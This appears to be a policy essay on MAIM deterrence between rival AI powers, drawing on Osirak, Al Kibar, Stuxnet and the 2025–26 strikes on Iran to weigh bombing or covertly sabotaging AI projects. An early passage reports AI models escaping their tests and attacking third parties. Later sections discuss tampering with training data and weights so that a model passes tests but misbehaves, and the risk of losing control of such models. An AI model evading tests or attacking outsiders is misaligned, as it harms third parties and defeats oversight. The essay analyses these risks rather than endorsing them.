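The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024. When Trump and Xi met in May 2026, they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. After they met again in September, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The next exchange is due by November. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026).

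The agreement came three weeks after the dispute over the CNAS report. Beijing evidently did not consider a think tank's discussion of bombing a reason to refuse talks, which fits Guancha's distinction between a report and a government decision. Stokes had recommended such talks, although he said beforehand that he did not expect a breakthrough.

An incident channel would be most useful when neither government wanted the incident. TechRadar points out that American companies have built AI models that escaped their tests and attacked third parties. If one of these models broke into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could easily mistake the break-in for the covert sabotage that American strategists have discussed in public. A quick call from Washington, with technical evidence, might prevent retaliation.

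The channel would help much less with deliberate sabotage. A government that had secretly damaged a rival's training run would have a strong reason to deny it, and its rival would know that. Even if an incident really were an accident, Beijing would need some way to check Washington's explanation before believing it, such as the company's records of what the model had done. American officials might hesitate to share those records, which could also help China learn how the model works.

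## Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria

American strategists have only discussed bombing a rival's AI project, so evidence about what such strikes achieve has to come from attacks on other technologies. Israel bombed an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. According to the foreword to a US Air Force study by Ford, people often raise the first strike as a model for later ones. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack on Iraq. It never condemned the attack on Syria, and Syria, rather than Israel, ended up before the Council.

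### Osirak, June 1981

Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor, which France was building for Iraq at a research centre near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. When the UN Security Council met on 12 June to hear Iraq's complaint, Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, argued that Iraq was preparing to build nuclear weapons.

Blum inferred much of his case from Iraq's purchases. In 1974 Iraq had tried to buy a 500-megawatt reactor of a type developed mainly to make plutonium for weapons. When that failed, it ordered Osirak and insisted on weapons-grade fuel, enriched to 93%, even when its supplier proposed a much lower grade. It was also acquiring a laboratory that could extract plutonium from used fuel. Yet Iraq had so much oil that it had little need of nuclear energy. Blum said that by the mid-1980s Iraq could have made three or four bombs from the reactor's fuel, or one plutonium bomb a year.

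Blum also said Israel struck when it did because it expected Osirak to start up by the beginning of September, and bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. Israel's deadline therefore came from the reactor's construction schedule, not from any Iraqi plan to attack. Blum nevertheless claimed self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter.

The strongest reply came from Sigvard Eklund, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iraq belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted the agency's safeguards, the inspections and accounts that show whether nuclear material has gone missing. According to the UN Security Council's *Official Records* (1981), Eklund told the Council that inspectors had accounted for all the nuclear material in January. Only about 12 kilograms of Osirak's uranium fuel had arrived, a third of what Blum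 said Iraq needed for a bomb, and inspectors would easily have noticed if any were missing. To make up to 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, Iraq would have had to surround the reactor's core with extra uranium, which an inspector could have seen just by looking.

Israel had also claimed that it destroyed a secret laboratory 40 metres below the reactor, but later corrected the depth to four metres. Eklund said inspectors knew the room well. It housed machinery for the reactor's control rods, and its concrete and steel ceiling made it useless for producing plutonium.

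Eklund had good evidence of what Iraq had done so far. Israel was worried about what Iraq would do in five years, which neither his evidence nor Israel's could show. Uganda's delegate dismissed Israel's evidence as "speculative conjecture".

In *Resolution 487*, adopted on 19 June 1981, the UN Security Council strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It told Israel not to repeat or threaten such acts, and considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress". The Council also called the strike a serious threat to the whole safeguards system and urged Israel, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA.

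The United States joined the Security Council's unanimous vote for the resolution condemning Israel, but its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, gave a narrow reason. She said Israel had violated the Charter because it had not exhausted peaceful means, which seems to leave some room for anticipatory self-defence once a government has done so. The resolution contained no sanctions, which Iraq's foreign minister blamed on the American veto.

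Ireland told the UN Security Council that it was deeply worried by Israel's claim to a right to strike again. According to Iraq, Prime Minister Menachem Begin had already said that Israel would try to destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it.

### Al Kibar, September 2007

On 6 September 2007, Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar in eastern Syria, a site the IAEA calls Dair Alzour. This time no ambassador defended the attack at the United Nations, and Israel did not officially acknowledge it until 2018.

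The IAEA had never inspected the building, because Syria had not declared it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) states that the agency did not receive the allegation that the building was a reactor until April 2008, seven months after Israel destroyed it. According to the allegation, the reactor was not yet operational and contained no nuclear material.

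Syria denied building a reactor. It let IAEA inspectors visit in June 2008. When the agency found particles of processed uranium, Syria replied that they came from Israel's bombs. Syria then refused to engage with the agency's questions, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the agency thought the building resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon.

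The following month the IAEA's board voted 17 to 6 to report Syria to the Security Council, according to Israel National News. Russia and China voted against the referral, and most of the other members abstained.

Israel's silence about the Syrian strike probably helped it, because other governments had no public claim of self-defence to reject and Syria could hardly demand redress for a reactor it said did not exist. But Syria had also hidden its reactor, whereas Iraq had opened its own to inspectors. Either difference could explain the milder reaction to the Syrian strike, and it is hard to separate them with only two cases.

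Hendrycks and colleagues hope that a state can lower its risk of attack by admitting inspectors to its AI projects. Iraq admitted inspectors, and Israel bombed its reactor anyway. Iraq's cooperation helped it mainly afterwards, when the UN Security Council cited its safeguards record while condemning Israel. We cannot tell from two strikes how many reactors escaped attack because inspections reassured a worried neighbour. But a government that expects inspections to protect its data centres would also need reason to think its rival will believe the inspectors.

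The Syrian case also shows that a strike can destroy the evidence that would justify it. In its board resolution, the IAEA (2011) acknowledged the "loss of information" at the site, and it reached its conclusion more than three and a half years after the bombing. Investigators might find it even harder to establish what a developer had been training in a ruined data centre, because the building would look much the same whatever the chips had been used for.

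### Did the attack on Osirak slow Iraq down?

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to reconstruct Iraq's nuclear programme. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), she found that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. She considered the first effect more important. *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to* (Carpenter and Grufman, 2011) quotes her conclusion that the main consequence was a "transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts.

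Before the strike, Iraq's pursuit of a weapon was "both directionless and disorganized", Braut-Hegghammer wrote in an article quoted by USC Dornsife. The reactor was not meant to supply a bomb. She says in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that Iraq wanted to learn skills it would need if it later obtained a better reactor that inspectors did not monitor. Three months after the bombing, Iraq set up a well-funded secret programme with its own staff, she wrote in a passage the New Statesman reproduced.

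RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) cites the political scientist Dan Reiter's estimate that Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Those increases, about 17-fold in staff and 25-fold in money, are weaker evidence than they look that Iraq's leaders had become more determined to build a bomb. The growth seems to cover a whole decade, because the larger staff figure matches one that the weapons inspector David Kay gave the US Senate in October 1991, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Iraq had also replaced a reactor bought from France with a secret effort to enrich uranium at home, which would need far more people and money even if its leaders were no more determined than before.

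Defenders of the strike can point to the same change of method, because Israel removed Iraq's most obvious route to plutonium and Iraq never rebuilt or replaced the reactor. Arms Control Wonk (2005) explains that losing the reactor pushed Iraq towards enrichment, but, like Reiter, it says the attack did not substantially delay the weapons programme and may have hastened it.

The strike's effect on when Iraq could have built a bomb depends on what Iraq would have done otherwise. Israel forecast an Iraqi weapons capability by the mid-1980s. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. If both estimates are right, the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb by about ten years. But if Iraq's programme would have continued to drift without the strike, the strike brought a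 bomb closer.

The second account fits the evidence better. For Israel's forecast to come true, Iraq would have had to divert fuel or make plutonium despite inspections, in a reactor that France had promised to shut down if Iraq misused it. Still, Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, and Saddam Hussein might have turned an unfocused programme into a serious weapons effort even if Israel had left Osirak alone.

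Neither account credits the bombing with ending the programme. The 1991 Gulf War interrupted it when, in Braut-Hegghammer's view, Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability. She also warns that a strike can drive a programme underground while giving outsiders a false sense of security. In 1985, for example, someone who knew only that Osirak had been destroyed could easily have thought the problem was solved.

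### What larger samples can show

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could identify from 1941 to 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Their tests supported the ideas that attacks are more likely between countries that have fought each other before, against highly autocratic governments, and between countries with conflicting foreign policies.

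The estimated coefficient for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. The link is clearly positive, but its size is very uncertain, as expected with so few attacks to study. Other researchers later reran the original data and code and got the same number. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it does not show that the result would hold under a different model.

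Fuhrmann and Kreps also found little evidence that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. States accept serious consequences when they feel threatened enough. This supports the forecast behind MAIM that a frightened government will act. It also casts doubt on whether a vote like the one on Resolution 487 can do much to prevent the next attack.

The sample probably overrepresents open governments with old archives. Historians can count bombings, but they know that a government seriously considered one only if somebody recorded the discussion and later released or described it. The number of attacks also depends on how an attack is defined. In a policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer counts only three discriminate attacks on nuclear infrastructure: the sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, Osirak and Al Kibar. A longer list has to include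 raids on nuclear sites during the Iran–Iraq War and the Gulf War, when the countries were already fighting, and those raids may be weak evidence about peacetime strikes.

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) examines whether bombing nuclear facilities affects proliferation. Simply comparing attacked countries with others would be misleading, because attackers choose their targets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five nuclear programmes are determined and five are hesitant. Each determined programme has an 80% chance of continuing and each hesitant one a 20% chance, whether or not it is bombed. If attackers bomb four of the determined programmes and one of the hesitant ones, on average 68% of the bombed programmes will continue, against 32% of the others. Bombing will appear to have more than doubled the chance that a country persists, even though it had no effect. If attackers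 instead preferred small programmes that were easy to destroy, bombing could look more effective than it was.

Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how far the nuclear programme has advanced. A country that has barely started may give up, because rebuilding looks too expensive and suppliers are hard to find. A country partway to producing its own nuclear fuel may be delayed but become more determined, as Iraq did. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and has a stronger reason to do so after an attack. Syria, which is not known to have rebuilt Al Kibar, would fit the first description, though the civil war that began in 2011 also gave its government more urgent problems. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and three attacks are far too few to test it.

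### From reactors to data centres

Osirak was a bottleneck because Iraq had bought the reactor from abroad and could not replace it. Such a bottleneck was unusual even in the nuclear field. *Osirak Redux?* (Raas and Long 2007) listed three facilities critical to any Iranian weapons effort and called Iran's nuclear complex a much harder target than Osirak.

Computing is easier to replace than a reactor, because a developer can move to another site or rent one. If it lost a 1,000-megawatt site and moved to an equally efficient 800-megawatt one, a training run that should have taken 100 days would take 125. It would also have to push other work off the second site, and it would lose any progress it had not saved elsewhere. These setbacks are real, but much smaller than Iraq's from losing its reactor.

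The concentrated supply of advanced chips is a closer match for Osirak, since a new factory takes years to build. An attacker that destroyed chips and also kept the developer from buying more could cause a much longer delay than one that did either alone. But the developer's government might respond as Iraq did, by giving up on foreign suppliers and building its own industry. China has already begun to do this under export controls alone.

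A leading AI project also has less room than Iraq's nuclear programme had to become more determined, because its developers are already racing. But after an attack, a government could take over private laboratories, spread their chips across smaller sites and stop publishing results. Even if the strike worked, these changes could make the next dangerous project harder to find, and MAIM depends on rivals being able to see each other's projects.

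Israel wanted to bomb Osirak before the reactor contained dangerous radioactive material. An attacker would face a roughly similar deadline with an AI project, which it would want to attack before the developer had a finished model to copy and hide. The AI deadline is harder to anticipate because further training on existing chips might give no outward sign, whereas Israel could follow the construction of a building and the delivery of fuel.

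The finding that retaliation rarely deters attackers is the hardest to apply to the United States and China. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had no nuclear weapons, and Israel struck partly to stop them from getting any. According to Braut-Hegghammer's brief, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War but did not. An American president considering bombing a Chinese AI project today would face a country that has had nuclear weapons since 1964.

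## Stuxnet and covert sabotage by software

A government that is afraid to bomb a nuclear power's AI project might try to secretly sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this kind of sabotage as "akin to Stuxnet", the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in mid-2010, after it had probably been active for a year or more. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it.

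### What the worm did

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Iran's main model, the IR-1, broke easily. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10% of IR-1s could fail in a normal year (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Institute for Science and International Security, 2010).

The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so someone, perhaps an unwitting employee, probably carried the worm in on a removable drive. Stuxnet then took over the equipment that set the centrifuges' speed. For 15 minutes it drove them towards a speed at which they would fly apart, then let them run normally for about 27 days. Next it slowed them for 50 minutes, and after another 27 days the cycle began again. During each attack it switched off the warnings that should have alerted the operators.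 Centrifuges at the plant often broke anyway, so operators who found damaged ones would have had good reason to blame the equipment.

An earlier version of Stuxnet, apparently active by late 2007, secretly closed valves in part of the plant. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough of them to make the operators suspicious. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange with Lucas Kello, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that the need for secrecy limited the whole operation, and that the attackers settled for making enrichment less efficient because they were worried about getting caught.

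### How much damage it did

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. If 10% normally failed each year, the plant would lose about 220 every three months, so Iran was replacing them at more than four times that rate. The worst-affected section of the plant had 18 groups of 164 centrifuges. Twelve of these groups were enriching uranium in June 2009, but only six were in November. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18.

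The evidence that Stuxnet broke these centrifuges is circumstantial. Albright and colleagues considered whether Iran had made that batch badly, though this would not explain why the centrifuges took so long to fail. They could not confirm that Natanz used the type of motor control that Stuxnet attacked, and even the IAEA did not know which type the plant had. But the worm's code contained a speed almost identical to the IR-1's intended running speed, which is hard to attribute to chance. They concluded that Stuxnet failed if its makers wanted to destroy every centrifuge, but that it might have succeeded for a while if they wanted to break a limited number and stay hidden.

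Iran's output of low-enriched uranium nevertheless rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when the country was probably losing the most centrifuges, and output stayed higher afterwards. The operators may have kept the working sections going by replacing broken machines quickly. Output was still far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce. A later draft report by the Institute, quoted in the news digest Daily Alert, found that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium.

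Other estimates of the damage are lower. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes Lindsay's judgement that Stuxnet "at best" produced a temporary slowdown in enrichment. An analysis published by Harvard's Belfer Center puts the setback at less than three months, and finds that the operation probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran.

In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) doubts that Stuxnet set Iran's nuclear program back considerably and argues that it may even have helped. Hopkins, in *Stuxnet virus may have actually helped the Iranian nuclear program*, quotes her as noting that the number of working centrifuges fell by more than 300 between May and August 2009, while Iran installed almost twice as many new ones. Iran also improved its centrifuges' performance and began enriching uranium to higher levels, which shortened the time it would need to make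 a bomb.

These experts rely on much the same inspection records, and disagree partly because nobody can tell from them what Iran would have done without the worm. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. At that average rate of about 1,490 kilograms a year, a three-month stoppage would have reduced the growth by only about 370 kilograms, or 5%. The totals are consistent with a short halt but not a long one. They also don't establish that Iran gained from the attack, because it might have improved its centrifuges at least as quickly without it.

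Barzashka's point about timing is stronger. She thinks a cyberattack could have caused a valuable delay if Iran had already been producing weapons-grade uranium, but in 2009 and 2010 Iran was not close to building a bomb. The attackers used up a rare opportunity, and Iran became more careful.

### How Iran and others responded

Iranian officials contradicted each other about the damage. On 23 November 2010, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said a virus had reached nuclear sites but vigilant staff had stopped it from doing harm. Within a week, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said it had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, describes even this admission as out of character for a government so secretive about its nuclear programme.

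Three months later, the state broadcaster Press TV said Iranian scientists had neutralized the worm, according to Trend's *Iran neutralizes nuclear malware* (2011). It cited the Institute's finding that the build-up of uranium had continued. In the same sentence of its report, the Institute also said that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme.

The discovery of Stuxnet may have hurt Iran too. The Institute, in comments that the Iran Times reprinted, thought Iran would now trust its smuggled equipment less and might make more of its own. That would cause delays, because Iranian factories produced worse parts. China is similarly suspicious of Nvidia's chips, although it has a much stronger industry than Iran had.

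Neither the United States nor Israel claimed responsibility at the time, so other governments had no public justification to accept or reject, as after the bombing of Al Kibar. Lawyers could still argue over whether the attack was an illegal use of force. The UN Security Council passed no resolution about Stuxnet. Its existing resolutions on the nuclear programme made demands of Iran, and the IAEA was reporting on Iran's compliance with three of them in the same month that Salehi and Ahmadinejad spoke.

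The worm also infected computers in other countries, including India, Indonesia, China, Britain and the United States. By early 2011 it had infected more than 60,000 computers, over half of them in Iran. Stuxnet checked each machine for particular industrial equipment before attacking, which is probably why Natanz is the only place it is known to have caused physical damage. But the attackers' software had spread to countries whose governments had no part in the dispute, and each new infection made discovery more likely. Lindsay notes that once researchers had found Stuxnet, Iran got free help from around the world in removing it.

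Over the next few years, Iran carried out more cyberattacks of its own. American officials blamed it for flooding the websites of US banks with traffic, and for an attack in August 2012 that wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. Revenge for Stuxnet is a plausible motive, but the targets fit at least as well with Iran's grievances over heavy new sanctions on its banks and oil, and over a different cyberattack on its oil industry in April 2012. Stuxnet probably encouraged Iran to invest in hacking, but the sequence of events alone can't show that Iran would have held back without it.

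### From centrifuges to training runs

Sabotage of AI training could look like ordinary faults, as Stuxnet's sabotage did at Natanz, but the damage may be easier to undo. Iran had to build a replacement for each broken centrifuge, while a developer that notices a problem can return to a saved version of its model. If sabotage spoils a week of training, the developer may lose that week and the money spent on electricity. The loss would be greater if the developer took months to notice, or if the attack also ruined the chips.

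An attacker also needs to know its target very well. According to the Belfer Center's analysis, much of the knowledge needed to run an industrial plant is never written down, so attackers need human spies, who are expensive and take risks. Lindsay says the Natanz attack followed years of planning and reconnaissance, and that the Bush administration reportedly authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Such a flaw may be enough to read an engineer's messages, but secretly spoiling a training run without stopping it would take much more knowledge. AI developers also change their systems often, and an attack that takes years to prepare would come too late against a rival that is six months ahead.

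Selective attacks on AI developers may also be harder. Stuxnet could identify its target by an unusual combination of industrial equipment, whereas competing AI developers use many of the same chips and programs. Software written to damage one company's training could spread to another company, perhaps in the attacker's own country.

Another problem is that once people know sabotage is possible, they may suspect it whenever something breaks, even if nobody caused the fault. In November 2010, after the discovery of Stuxnet, the IAEA reported that enrichment at Natanz had stopped. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, called the halt mysterious and asked whether the worm was responsible.

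Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival sabotages 10% of a developer's training runs, and that 90% of the sabotaged runs and 30% of the others give disappointing results. Out of every 100 runs, 36 will disappoint, and the rival will have sabotaged nine of those. A developer that blamed its rival for every bad result would be wrong three times out of four. If the developer believed that the rival sabotaged half the runs, it would think each bad result 75% likely to be an attack. A government that announces a policy of sabotage encourages rival developers to believe that sabotage is this common, even if it has not attacked anyone.

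A government that suspects sabotage could retaliate for what was only a software bug. Suspicion could also make developers more stubborn, because a failed run would give them less reason to conclude that their approach doesn't work.

### A secret threat

As long as Stuxnet stayed secret, it could break centrifuges but could not persuade Iran to stop building them. Iran kept installing more during the attacks, as one would expect if it thought the breakdowns were a maintenance problem. Lindsay thinks most cyber weapons are equally useless for making threats, because the target can fix a vulnerability once it learns of it.

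Defenders of MAIM can reply that a state need not reveal its methods to be feared. After 2010, it was public knowledge that somebody could damage a plant that had no internet connection. Stuxnet therefore gave its presumed makers a reputation for being able to do this, even though they lost that particular means of access.

That reputation did not visibly deter Iran. Its stockpile and its number of working centrifuges kept growing until November 2013, when it agreed to freeze parts of the programme temporarily after years of sanctions and negotiation. Fear of more sabotage may have contributed to that decision, but its effect would be hard to separate from other causes. Stuxnet was also not designed as a threat, so Iran's behaviour is only indirect evidence about a policy that states announce in advance.

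In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Lindsay adds that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is intact, that is, when fear of the consequences keeps states from fighting openly. A state that chooses hidden sabotage may therefore be showing that it wants to avoid war. If so, a rival that discovers the sabotage might reasonably conclude that missiles are unlikely to follow, which would make the more severe threats on MAIM's escalation ladder less credible.

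Secret sabotage can still be useful without deterring anyone if it delays the target, but it may have to continue for years. In a later talk at the Hertie School, Lindsay treats Stuxnet as part of a series of campaigns over two decades. Anyone relying on sabotage to delay a rival AI project would likewise need new ways in as the rival closed the old ones, and each attempt would risk exposure.

### Damage that makes an AI system less safe

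Stuxnet broke some of the centrifuges at Natanz, but this did not make the uranium enriched there more dangerous. Sabotaging an AI model might make the model more dangerous. If the attacker only slows the training or breaks chips, the developer ends up with the same model later. But Hendrycks and colleagues also mention tampering with training data and model weights, which changes what the model learns. They expect the result to be a lacklustre system, though the attacker can't be sure of that because it probably can't test the altered system.

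A badly damaged model would probably perform so poorly that nobody would use it. Subtler damage is more worrying, because the model might pass the developer's tests and then behave unpredictably in situations they didn't cover. The developer might also train a weak model further, which could restore its abilities without removing the fault. If the model then helped to design its successors, they might inherit the fault.

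Sabotage reduces the overall danger only if it lowers the chance that a project produces a dangerously powerful system by a larger factor than it raises the chance that the developer loses control of one. Suppose an untouched project has a 20% chance of producing such a system, and its developer would lose control of it 10% of the time. The total risk is 2%. If sabotage halves the first chance but triples the second, the risk rises to 3%. These numbers are invented, and Stuxnet provides no basis for choosing better ones, but they illustrate how an attack can make an AI project both less likely to succeed and more likely to cause a disaster.

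A saboteur that feared loss of control would have reason to warn the developer that its model was damaged. But the warning would reveal the attack and help the developer repair the model and rejoin the race. A government worried mainly about domination by its rival might say nothing, and the rival might then use the system without knowing it was faulty. The government could avoid this danger by attacking the data centre's power or cooling instead, but then the developer would probably realize it was under attack.

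## The strikes on Iran's nuclear programme in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Natanz, the Iranian enrichment plant that the Stuxnet worm had secretly attacked about fifteen years earlier. They acted without the approval of the UN Security Council, and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. This is the largest recent test of forcible nonproliferation, and Hendrycks and Khoja used American action against Iran to explain how MAIM would work.

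### Two rounds of war

Israel attacked Iranian military and nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, after difficult talks between Washington and Tehran that spring. A day earlier, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. On 22 June the United States joined the attack and struck Natanz, the deeply buried enrichment plant at Fordow, and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. At Isfahan it reportedly aimed only at surface targets, because even its heaviest bombs would not have reached the tunnels underneath. Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar the next day and claimed self-defence, according to Iran International's *Iran tells UN its strike on US base in Qatar was defensive* (2025). A ceasefire ended the fighting after 12 days.

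Talks resumed in February 2026. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, attended a round on 17 February to advise on verification. On 28 February, the United States and Israel began a much larger war, and their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 2 March, Grossi still had no indication that the strikes had hit nuclear facilities. The two countries have since struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan again, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) ("Tehran refuses the IAEA access to its damaged sites"). Iran attacked targets in American allies around the Gulf, including data centres, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping.

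The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but observers disagree about whether the war is over. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) dates the war's end to a memorandum that the two governments agreed to in June. But the ceasefire collapsed in July, and the CBS News *Live Updates* of 4 December still describe a war. By then the US Navy's blockade of Iran had turned back or diverted at least 163 vessels. Iran was refusing to reopen the strait until Washington met seven conditions. President Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government.

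### The reasons the attackers gave

A state that uses force in self-defence has to report it to the Security Council. Dorothy Shea, then acting US ambassador, did so in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025*, and her successor Michael Waltz did so in the US Mission's *Letter dated 10 March 2026*. Both mixed three kinds of claim:

| Claim | Shea, June 2025 | Waltz, March 2026 |
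|---|---|---|
| Continuing conflict | Israel's strikes were the latest stage of a long conflict, in which Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024 | The new war was the latest stage of the same conflict |
| Imminence | Names no attack that Iran was about to launch | Names no such attack, but wants Iran's conduct since 1979 to count in judging imminence |
| Prevention | The aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium before it could obtain and use a weapon | Iran was building missiles to shield a revived nuclear programme |

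The claim of prevention explains the purpose of the 2025 strikes, but they are easier to defend as part of a continuing conflict, since a country already at war doesn't have to show that a new attack is coming. Washington could not easily claim a continuing conflict with Beijing, because the two have no comparable history of armed attacks on each other. MAIM could create such a history, though. If two rivals sabotaged each other's AI projects for years, either could describe an air strike as the latest stage of an existing conflict.

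Waltz's treatment of imminence is just as elastic. It relies on how Iran has behaved since 1979, which is evidence of what sort of government Iran has rather than of whether it was about to attack. Shea reasoned in the same way when she wrote that it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that Iran would leave a nuclear weapon unused. She was forecasting how a hostile state would use a weapon it did not have, and MAIM requires governments to make a similar forecast about superintelligence.

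The attackers' aims also grew between 2025 and 2026. Shea described the American strikes of 2025 as directed solely at the nuclear programme. Waltz's reasons for the 2026 war included protecting American forces, shipping and allies, and the attackers began it by killing Iran's head of state. MIRI's draft treaty forbids states from using an attack on an AI project to pursue regime change or wider military goals. The Iranian case shows how quickly attackers might exceed such a limit when their first strikes don't resolve the dispute.

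Iran answered that self-defence requires an armed attack to have occurred. In a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated, Iran called the American strikes aggression and stressed that the sites were under IAEA safeguards. It also cited the Security Council's condemnation of the raid on Osirak, as The New Region's *Iran urges UN to 'condemn' Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025) reported. The American case was also only as strong as Israel's own claim of self-defence, because Shea said the United States was defending Israel.

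### What inspectors knew about a bomb

In 1981 the IAEA could account for all of Iraq's nuclear material, but in 2025 it was less sure about Iran's. That June, Grossi warned that Iran's failure to cooperate fully was preventing independent checks on its nuclear activities, according to UN News' *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks* (2025). Inspectors had found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared, and Iran had not satisfactorily explained them despite years of questions.

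Inspectors could still count the uranium at declared sites. Just before the first strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%. A bomb needs about 90%, but a country that reaches 60% has already done nearly all the work of separation. In natural uranium, each kilogram of the useful isotope, uranium-235, is mixed with about 140 kilograms of other uranium. At 60%, only about 0.7 kilograms of the other uranium remains, and at 90%, about 0.1.

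That gave Iran the means to move quickly towards a bomb, but the IAEA had not found that it was building one. Arab News' *Iran 'is not and was not' developing nuclear weapons* quotes Grossi in its title. He presumably meant recent years, because the agency believes Iran had an organized weapons programme until 2003. In October 2025 he told reporters that the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to make them, but that this did not mean Iran had a bomb, as Newsday reported.

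The attackers' case therefore depended on a decision that Iran might make later. Inspectors could say how much uranium Iran had and roughly how fast it could enrich more, but they could not tell what its leaders would decide.

In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could no longer rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, though it did not report finding any diversion. It had been unable to check, largely because Iran had kept inspectors out of the sites since Israel and the United States bombed them.

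### Damage, delay and the missing uranium

Trump said in 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The damage to known buildings seems to have lasted. La Nouvelle Tribune reported that Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any damaged facilities.

Estimates of the delay differed widely from the start. An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked in June 2025, suggested a few months, but in July the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years. Neither estimate has been tested, because both depend on how long Iran would need once it tried to recover, and nobody outside Iran can say with confidence that it has begun to try.

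The Arms Control Association says the war did not destroy the programme, because Iran still has nuclear material. In June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment facility in the Isfahan complex, and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked. Inspectors have never seen the facility and don't know whether the bombing damaged it.

Iran is believed to keep its most highly enriched uranium in tunnels at Isfahan. In its November report, the IAEA noted regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. Satellite pictures can't show whether Iran is moving uranium towards the uninspected facility or the traffic has an ordinary explanation. The agency has also lost track of nearly 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

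If the 440.9-kilogram stockpile could supply ten bombs, about 44 kilograms might supply one. An attack that destroyed 90% of the stockpile could therefore leave enough for a weapon, provided Iran could still enrich it further. This standard is much harder to meet than the one for an attack on a reactor, where a ruined building is good evidence of success.

### The end of routine inspection

Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost every day. After the first war, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the Supreme National Security Council, the country's top security body, took over decisions on inspectors' access. Inspectors slowly returned, and by 19 November 2025 they had visited many of the undamaged facilities, Grossi told the IAEA's board.

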